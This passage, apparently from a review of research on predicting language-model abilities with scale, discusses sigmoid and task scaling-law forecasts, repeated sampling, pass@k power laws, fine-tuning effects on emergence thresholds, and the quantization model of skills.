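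On all four tasks, Ruan and colleagues' predictions for the held-out models had a much lower mean squared error than predictions from training computation. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to forecast where scores would start to rise sharply. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts remained accurate. These results are strong evidence that some abilities on the 2022 list were predictable after all.

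However, each forecast used the stronger model's own benchmark scores. The method can predict how an existing model will do on a task it has not been tested on. To forecast a model that does not exist yet, a developer must first predict its position on the three dimensions. This may be feasible, because Ruan and colleagues found that the first dimension rises almost linearly with the logarithm of computation within each family, but it adds another source of error.

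The GPT-3 addition scores show how unreliable a sigmoid can be when it is fitted to only a few weak models. A sigmoid through the scores of the smallest model and the 6.7-billion-parameter model predicts the largest model's 80% no better than the straight line through the same two points, which fell far short. A sigmoid through the scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters overshoots, predicting 99.9%.

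Larger collections of models also tend to show gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 public models. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But a smooth trend across thousands of models does not rule out sudden jumps within one family, because differences between families can hide them.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

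Many forecasts of downstream capabilities fail even though pretraining loss is predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the problem to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one.

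They measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly models' scores correlated with their training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Only 40% of questions exceeded 0.75 when the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to the available options, and even fewer did when the score was accuracy.

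The Brier score, which had smoothed out some of LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 critique, did not restore the lost correlation. A continuous metric can remove an artificial jump and still be hard to predict. The errors also don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the right answer is the most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases. This might allow separate forecasts for each option, but at any given probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

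### Easy and hard questions can cancel out

An average can also stay flat while the model's answers change a lot. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. These opposing trends roughly cancelled out in the average until performance on the easy questions started to recover, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in five BIG-bench tasks.

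Some hard questions have a wrong answer that models start to favor as they improve. One asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but ignores the negation scores worse than one that guesses.

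Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. This predicted the later rise on MMLU, BIG-bench arithmetic and Persian questions better than a sigmoid did. They criticised earlier sigmoid forecasts, including those of Ruan and colleagues, because such methods usually fit the curve partly to models already past the threshold.

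Their own test benefited from hindsight, though. They identified each threshold by eye from the jump, and they chose curve shapes to match patterns they had already seen. A developer whose models were all below the threshold would not know how close the threshold was. They also fitted the easy questions with a fifth-degree polynomial, which can rise or fall sharply outside the range of the data.

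### How often simple laws fit

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance followed a simple function of pretraining loss. It did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was noisy, showed no trend or jumped.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose curves had the right shape. Lourie and colleagues did not test forecasts by hiding the larger models' results and trying to predict them, so the share of tasks that a developer could forecast may be lower. It could also be higher, because they counted S-shaped curves as irregular, and Ruan and colleagues had some success forecasting those.

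The same task can also look predictable in one study and unpredictable in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in a second, which used a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but they did show a trend in a second study with a wider range.

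Papers from 2026 mostly describe task scores as difficult to forecast, but some identify conditions that make forecasting easier. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss tracks ability across model sizes and architectures as long as the pretraining data stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also cites work in which accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled settings. A developer scaling up one recipe is therefore more likely to be able to forecast scores from loss than an outsider comparing models from different companies. Because tasks scale in such different ways, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a predictor that learns from data.

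*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried earlier scaling laws on harder reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Small models may all score near zero on these tasks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this problem by giving models hints, so that even small ones get some answers right.

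## Code models sampled up to 100,000 times per problem

When small models all score zero on a test, researchers can give them hints, as in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, or let them try many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled small language models up to 100,000 times per problem. They found success rates of around 0.001% and used such rates to predict how well a larger model would do.

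### Sampling until a success

Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance, which works poorly when success is rare. With Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, the evaluator instead keeps sampling until the model has solved the problem r times, records the number of attempts K, and estimates the success rate as r/K. If r is 2 and the second success comes on attempt 400, the estimate is 0.5%. The number of attempts ranges from a few on easy problems to thousands on hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and limited attempts to 10,000 on coding problems and 100,000 on other tasks.

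The estimate r/K is the success rate that makes the observed K most probable, but it is too high on average when r is small. If the true rate is 1%, the estimates average 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2, because an early success produces a very high estimate. Averaging over many problems does not remove this bias. It may not have affected all of the results, though, because the scores that Hu and colleagues list for two coding problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a fixed 1,600 attempts at each.

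PassUntil also needs a task on which guessing almost never works, so it does not suit multiple-choice tests.

### The task scaling law

Hu and colleagues derived the expected trend from the law for loss. In a model with N parameters, the loss on token i of a correct answer is roughly

loss = cᵢN^(−a) + Lᵢ

where cᵢ and a are positive constants and Lᵢ is the part of the loss that scale cannot remove. They assumed that a strong enough model could solve the problem, so that Lᵢ is about zero, and that every token improves at the same rate a. The probability of each token is e^(−loss). Multiplying these probabilities together gives the task scaling law:

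success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−a))

where c is the sum of the cᵢ. Taking logarithms twice turns this into

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − a log N

so a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log N should be a straight line with slope −a.

On ordinary axes, the same curve looks like a jump, much as exact-match accuracy does in arithmetic. With c = 3, a = 0.5 and N in billions, the success rate would be 0.008% at 100 million parameters, 5% at 1 billion, 39% at 10 billion and 74% at 100 billion. On a test of 100 questions with one attempt at each, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero.

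The derivation also assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than all the others. This is doubtful for code, since many different programs can pass the same tests. The law is therefore an approximation that needs checking against data.

### Predicting a model with 2.4 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The first series learned from code alone and the second from code mixed with other text. In each series, they used the six smaller models to predict the largest one's performance. Their main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests, which run a model's program and check its output. They also used two BIG-bench tasks, which involve naming a film from emojis and answering questions about dates.

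| Test | Series | Actual success rate | Prediction from one curve for the whole test | Prediction from a curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1 | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

A single curve missed the HumanEval score by 9% of its value in the first series and 21% in the second. Some problems are easy for a small model while others are barely solvable, so the average may not follow the law even if each problem does. Fitting a curve to each problem cut the errors to 0.05% and 2.9%, but on Emoji Movie it raised the error from 9% to 19%. The 0.05% error is the best of four results and is probably partly due to luck.

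Some problems had too few successes to fit a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues predicted the largest model's loss on the reference solution and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship between loss and success rate on easier problems. They also dropped 9 of the 50 film questions because the titles were common words, such as "It", which models of any size could produce by chance.

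The more serious limitation is that the prediction covered only a small increase in scale. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest model and used about 2.5 times as much training computation. It still failed HumanEval problems 94% of the time. The experiment shows that researchers can predict a low success rate from even lower ones, but it does not test whether they can predict when a model will become reliable.

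Two individual problems show in more detail how success rates changed with model size. On the easier one, the rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so in this case occasional success came before fairly reliable success. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded at rates equivalent to 1, 3 and 13 times in 1,600 attempts. The smallest models' complete failure therefore did not mean that slightly larger models would fail too.

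It would still be hard to predict how large a model must be to solve the harder problem reliably. Under the task scaling law, a line through the first and last of the problem's three non-zero scores reaches 50% success at about 260 billion parameters. One more success in the first model's 1,600 attempts would move that point to about 1.2 trillion parameters.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI had already attempted a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes HumanEval forecasts based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They used a law of the same form, with training computation C in place of the number of parameters:

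−(average of log(success rate)) = aC^(−b)

OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

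GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, so this is much stronger evidence that low success rates in small models can help predict a capable one. However, OpenAI predicted an average of the logarithms of success rates, not the 67% itself. This average gives extra weight to hard problems. For example, success rates of 100% and 1% have an ordinary average of 50.5%, but their average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 10%. OpenAI also did not disclose GPT-4's size or training computation, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast.

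The forecast depended on partial success because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once in many attempts. It suspected that the law also held for the remaining problems but could not show this.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar law on Pythia, a family of public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On 128 school maths problems, they could reliably predict the largest model's pass@1 and pass@100 only if the fit included models that used at least about a hundredth as much computation as the largest. For pass@10,000, they needed models that used about a thirtieth as much. OpenAI extrapolated a thousandfold, well outside this range, and may have succeeded partly because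 it left out the hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty.

### Accelerated emergence

Some tasks improve faster than the task scaling law predicts. Hu and colleagues found some of these among eight BIG-bench tasks called unnatural in-context learning. In each task, the model sees four examples of an odd rule and has to apply the rule again. One rule turns 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!. The team tested 20 questions per task, with up to 100,000 attempts at each.

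On five of the eight tasks, the graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log N curved downwards instead of staying straight. Since this quantity falls as the success rate rises, the curve means that progress sped up as models grew, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. Anyone who fitted the law to the smaller models would have noticed their partial success but underestimated the larger models' scores.

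On the other three tasks, one or both of the two smallest models failed in all 100,000 attempts, which puts a 95% upper bound of 0.003% on the success rate for each question. Larger models sometimes succeeded, so failure at a small scale did not rule out the ability at a larger one. The failures also left too few points to identify the shape of the curve.

Researchers often suggest that abilities emerge suddenly because tasks have several steps. Hu and colleagues proved that this cannot explain accelerated emergence if each step follows the task scaling law. The success rate on the whole task is then

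exp(−(c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂) + …))

As N grows, the terms with a large a shrink fastest, leaving the steps that improve most slowly, so the curve flattens. Suppose a task has two steps, with c₁ = 10, a₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 and a₂ = 0.2, and N is in billions. At 1 billion parameters, the success rate is 0.0006%. Extending the curve's slope from there predicts 80% at 100 billion parameters, but the true rate is 41%. Having several steps can still make progress look sudden on ordinary axes, but it makes progress slower than the law predicts.

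As an alternative, Hu and colleagues suggested that a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. If each circuit follows the law and the best one determines the result, a circuit that starts out worse but improves faster will eventually become the best, and the slope will steepen, as it does in the data. A curve based on two circuits fitted better than the original law, but it has twice as many adjustable constants and was fitted to only seven models. Hu and colleagues call their validation superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

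Some of the same researchers later used competition between mechanisms to produce a sudden jump in performance in very small models. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. When the models also had to memorise random answers to subtraction problems, they stayed near zero on new additions until they were about 1,570 times larger than models trained on addition alone. Giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced the size required. A threshold can therefore depend on what else a model has to learn, but the experiment does not show that such competition caused the acceleration in Hu and colleagues' language models.

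### How success grows with more attempts

A model of the same size can also solve more problems if it has more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem. On CodeContests, which contains competitive programming problems, Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% at pass@1 to 7.1% at pass@10,000. On MATH, which contains competition maths problems, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57%.

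By contrast, none of the eight Pythia models, including the one with 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models' training data contained less code. If so, neither more attempts nor six times as many parameters as Gemma-2B made up for the smaller amount of code.

For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could describe the growth of pass@k approximately as

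pass@k ≈ exp(ak^b)

with a and b both negative. The share of problems left unsolved therefore eventually falls as a power of k. This is surprising, because the probability of failing any one problem k times is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the difference to how difficulty varies across problems. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, the failure rate after nine attempts would be 0.2%. Easy problems are soon solved, so the average comes to depend on a few very hard ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1).

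*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that, under the power law, each halving of the failure rate multiplies the number of attempts needed by a fixed factor. If failure falls as k^(−0.3), that factor is about ten. The paper also notes that more sampling cannot solve a problem whose success rate is exactly zero.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such long runs by predicting pass@k from fewer attempts. They criticised earlier forecasts for fitting straight lines to pass@k values that were not independent, because all were calculated from the same samples. Instead, they assumed that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and used most attempts on the hardest problems. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the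 results from 10,000 attempts per problem.

Such forecasts still depend on the assumed distribution. With one attempt per problem, a model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves the same half of the problems would both score about 50%, but their pass@2 scores would be 75% and 50%. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per problem do not, in general, determine pass@k for k greater than n, even with unlimited problems. In four sets of Brown and colleagues' results, 16 attempts per problem would leave the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600.

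Even very large samples leave it unclear whether a model can't solve many problems or solves them only rarely. In the same data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Its success rate on each of these could be exactly zero or as high as 0.03%, so a million attempts at one problem could produce anywhere from no correct solutions to about 300.

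### The cost and the need for a checker

To get r successes on a problem, PassUntil needs r/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. A single success at a rate of 0.001% therefore takes about 100,000 attempts. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the cap of 10,000 attempts per problem allowed up to 1.64 million programs per model. Sampling on this scale is affordable mainly for small models and short answers. In Brown and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, one attempt by the inexpensive DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct cost $0.0072, so 100,000 attempts at every bug would cost $216,000.

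Finding the rare successes in practice requires an automatic checker. Without one, a model may produce a correct answer that nobody can pick out. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of MATH problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

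The checker has to be very accurate when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem 0.001% of the time and the checker wrongly accepts 0.01% of all attempts, about ten out of eleven recorded successes will be false. To see whether the successes were real, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accepted solutions to school maths problems. They found valid reasoning in 96, including most of the solutions to problems the model rarely solved.

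Checkers can also mark correct answers as failures. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with Python reference solutions had tests that rejected at least one supposedly correct solution. Among the school maths problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

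## GSM8K and MMLU: how task data moves the threshold

Repeated sampling can uncover a very low success rate without changing the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can raise a model's score above the floor without making the model bigger. Hints in the prompt and easier problems in reinforcement learning can do this too. A threshold in parameters or FLOPs therefore depends partly on how much task data the models were trained on. Most of the evidence comes from two tests, GSM8K and MMLU. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, which models usually answer by writing out their working. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam that Wu and Lo divided by difficulty.

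### Forecasting a threshold from fine-tuned models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when models would start to succeed at a task, using only models that still failed it. They measured scale by pretraining loss L and described the score on a task as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the floor, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises after that. Better models have lower losses, so a higher E means that weaker models can do the task.

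Fine-tuning raised E, and more examples raised it further. Snell and colleagues described this with an "emergence law":

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. With k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.8, for example, E would be 2.53 after 5,000 examples and 2.19 after 500. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt. With five examples, E would be 1.83. A developer whose best model had a loss of 2.1 could measure the first two thresholds and extrapolate to the third.

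They tested the law on OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in training. They fitted it on six to nine copies of the smallest model, all at or close to the floor when prompted, then compared the forecasts with the larger models' results. Besides GSM8K and MMLU, they used CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The losses below are in nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms.

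| Task | Actual threshold | Predicted threshold | Error | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.769 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

The lead is how much more training compute the first model past the threshold used than the largest-compute model needed for a successful forecast. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs were enough to predict a threshold that larger models crossed at about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

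Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was off by no more than 0.1 nats. This is a generous margin, since the training losses of Meta's Llama 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters differ by that much. The forecasts were also sensitive to which copies of the small model were included. Leaving out the last copy raised the CommonsenseQA error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On GSM8K, the forecast narrowly failed without the last three copies but succeeded without the last four, and the 3.9-fold lead depends on that success.

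They also used the law to forecast the threshold for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Llama 2 solved 0.04% of them at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 0.16% at 70 billion. The forecast was about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider interval of 225 to 830 billion. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data.

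Snell and colleagues extrapolated across a fourfold increase in compute, far less than the thousandfold increase OpenAI covered for GPT-4. But they started from models that failed almost completely when prompted, whereas OpenAI relied on problems that its small models sometimes solved.

### Giving every model the same task training

Base models differ in how much task data they were trained on. The developers of Qwen 1.5 deliberately put instructions and answers into its pretraining data, while Pythia's data probably contained little of either. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the use of such data "training on the test task". It differs from leaking the test questions, because developers can train a model on multiple-choice exams without including any MMLU questions.

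"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Both gaps became small and statistically insignificant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored at chance improved by double digits.

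To test whether task training could produce such gaps between newer and older models, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then removed the lead.

The same training lowered the thresholds. Among the older models, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about 10^22 FLOPs, roughly the computation used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they rose above chance at about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, a threshold about 17 times lower and roughly the computation used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The scores also became easier to predict, with a straight line against the logarithm of computation explaining 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

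The larger Pythia models were already better prepared for MMLU before fine-tuning. But every Pythia model scored at chance then, so a tester could easily have concluded that making Pythia bigger didn't improve this ability. After fine-tuning, Pythia followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

The scoring rule can't explain this result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues re-scored MMLU with the Brier score, and the sharp rise between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs remained. The rise disappeared when they kept the original metric and added task data.

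### Comparing models at equal loss

Task data changes what a model can do for a given amount of computation. The amount of ordinary pretraining data also matters, because a small model trained on more of it can reach the same loss as a larger one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models of different sizes with the same loss also have the same abilities. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text.

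Models of different sizes scored almost identically on 12 tests when their loss was equal. On eight, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam called C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

Du and colleagues still found thresholds for MMLU and C-Eval when they used continuous metrics. The Brier score improved before those thresholds, but only towards 0.75, which a model can get on four-option questions without knowing any answers, by giving every option a probability of 25%.

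Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Under this definition, the size a model needs depends on its data. If the amount of training data is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that extra parameters cannot remove and N₀ and α are constants. The loss reaches a threshold η when

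N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training data lowers L∞ and therefore the number of parameters a model needs. With η = 2.2 and α = 0.3, lowering L∞ from 1.7 to 1.6 cuts that number by 46%. A model that fails may therefore succeed at the same size if it is trained on more data.

### When the training data differ

The 2.2 threshold applies only to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used. In OpenLLaMA, GSM8K scores began to rise at a loss of 1.98 and MMLU scores at 1.81. Du and colleagues warn that losses on different texts are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring all models on one public set of text.

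Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different data. The first version began to beat chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.23 and the second at 2.32, both measured on the same held-out web text. Snell and colleagues took the second version's success at a higher loss as a sign of better training data. However, the two versions also split text into tokens differently, which affects the average loss per token and may explain some of the gap.

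Later work supports loss as a predictor of ability only when the pretraining data stays the same. Under that condition, a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, cited in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the link between loss and ability held even across different tokenizers. The link can weaken or break when the data changes. Du and colleagues cite a study by Shin and colleagues in which models with lower loss were not always better at learning from examples in their prompts. Berti and colleagues conclude that loss can stop predicting ability entirely when the test material differs from the training data. A developer who changes the data mixture would therefore have to measure the threshold again.

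### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a mechanism that would explain both the smooth loss curve and the importance of data. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. If k is a skill's place in this order, the share of training examples that need it is

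p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each example needs one skill, and that its loss is b if the model lacks the skill and a if the model has it. After the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is approximately

L_n = a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

Each skill arrives in a jump, but the average loss follows a smooth power law because it combines a very large number of jumps.

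Either parameters or data can limit how many skills a model learns. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, a model twice as large has room for twice as many. If a model needs to see τ examples of a skill to learn it, a dataset of D examples is large enough when D · p_k ≥ τ. The threshold for skill k is therefore

D = τ / p_k

so doubling a skill's frequency halves the amount of data needed to learn it.

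Suppose α = 1, which makes p_k about 0.61/k². Suppose also that a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill, and that learning it lowers the loss on those examples by 1 nat. The table shows skill number 100 as the dataset grows. Excess loss is the part of the average loss that comes from skills the model has not yet learned.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Excess loss | Examples of skill 100 | Examples if it were ten times as common |
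|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.0809 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 24 | 0.0248 | 6 | 61 |
| 1 million | 77 | 0.0078 | 61 | 608 |
| 10 million | 246 | 0.0025 | 608 | 6,079 |

The excess loss falls smoothly, by a factor of a little over three for every tenfold increase in data, but skill 100 appears suddenly, at about 1.64 million examples. If the developer adds material that makes the skill ten times as common, it appears at about 164,000 examples.

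A tester who examined the model at 1 million examples would see complete failure on skill 100, although 65% more data would be enough to learn it. The tester could not predict this from the loss, because learning the skill lowers the average by only 0.00006 nats. Two models with almost the same loss could therefore differ completely on the skill. Counting the relevant training examples would be more informative, since the model already has 61 of the 100 it needs. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities this way, using how often a skill would help predict the training text.

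The model could also explain why performance improved gradually on some BIG-bench tasks and jumped on others. If a task draws on many skills spread widely through the order, performance improves a little with each skill learned, but it jumps if the task depends on one skill or on several close together in the order.

### Evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 parity problems, each using a different set of three bits, and made some problems much more common than others. The networks learned each problem suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, at least on data designed to suit it.

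The evidence from real text was weaker. Across Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped all at once, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They concede that a gradual underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

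Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea of many small jumps at a much larger scale, in more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short part of training and then levelled off. Across runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time. The drops had similar shapes, so Wang and colleagues could reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell mainly from the number of tokens the model was learning at each stage.

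They also used these timings to change the training data, giving more weight to samples whose tokens the model was about to learn. Validation loss then fell 11% faster, which is good evidence that the choice of data affects when learning happens. However, they fitted a single S-shaped drop to each token, which can hide smaller improvements at other times. Loss on a token is also a much narrower measure than success on a task such as GSM8K.

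Frequency in the training data is probably not the only thing that determines the order in which models learn tasks. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of nine models from four families. The models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even though one was trained mainly on code and another mainly on ordinary language. If frequency alone set the order, such different data should have changed it more.

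Liu and colleagues also found that models usually learned combined tasks after learning their parts. Models learned to turn "run" into "running" and to write in capitals before they could turn "run" directly into "RUNNING". The quantization model treats skills as independent, so it leaves out such prerequisites. Extra examples of a combined task may not help much if a model hasn't yet learned one of the parts.

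*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how fast loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. A smooth loss curve also doesn't prove that separate skills exist. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of the text to predict how loss falls with more data: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the results of models trained on two small collections of text.

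*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to cases where developers are running out of text, and assumes that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills. In the worked example, showing the model its 61 examples of skill 100 twice would not count as 122 examples. A developer would need new examples to bring the threshold forward.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or install it?

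If a model passes a test only after fine-tuning, it may already have had an ability that the earlier testing failed to elicit, or the fine-tuning may have taught it something new. The right explanation seems to differ between MMLU and GSM8K.

On MMLU, fine-tuning appears mainly to reveal what models already know and to teach them to answer multiple-choice questions. The standard test shows the model four options and has it pick one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran a "cloze" version, in which the model sees only the question and the tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this version, so they probably did not know more. Testers normally run ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in cloze form, and newer models had no significant lead there either. A large lead appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo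 and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from other tests removed that lead.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) provides more evidence that handling a question format is a separate skill. It tracks when one model could first handle different kinds of factual question during training. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it could not reliably judge whether a statement was true until the third stage of pretraining. Learning the format also did not give the model access to everything it knew. Facts that had first appeared in another format showed up in multiple-choice answers by the expected time in only 72% of cases.

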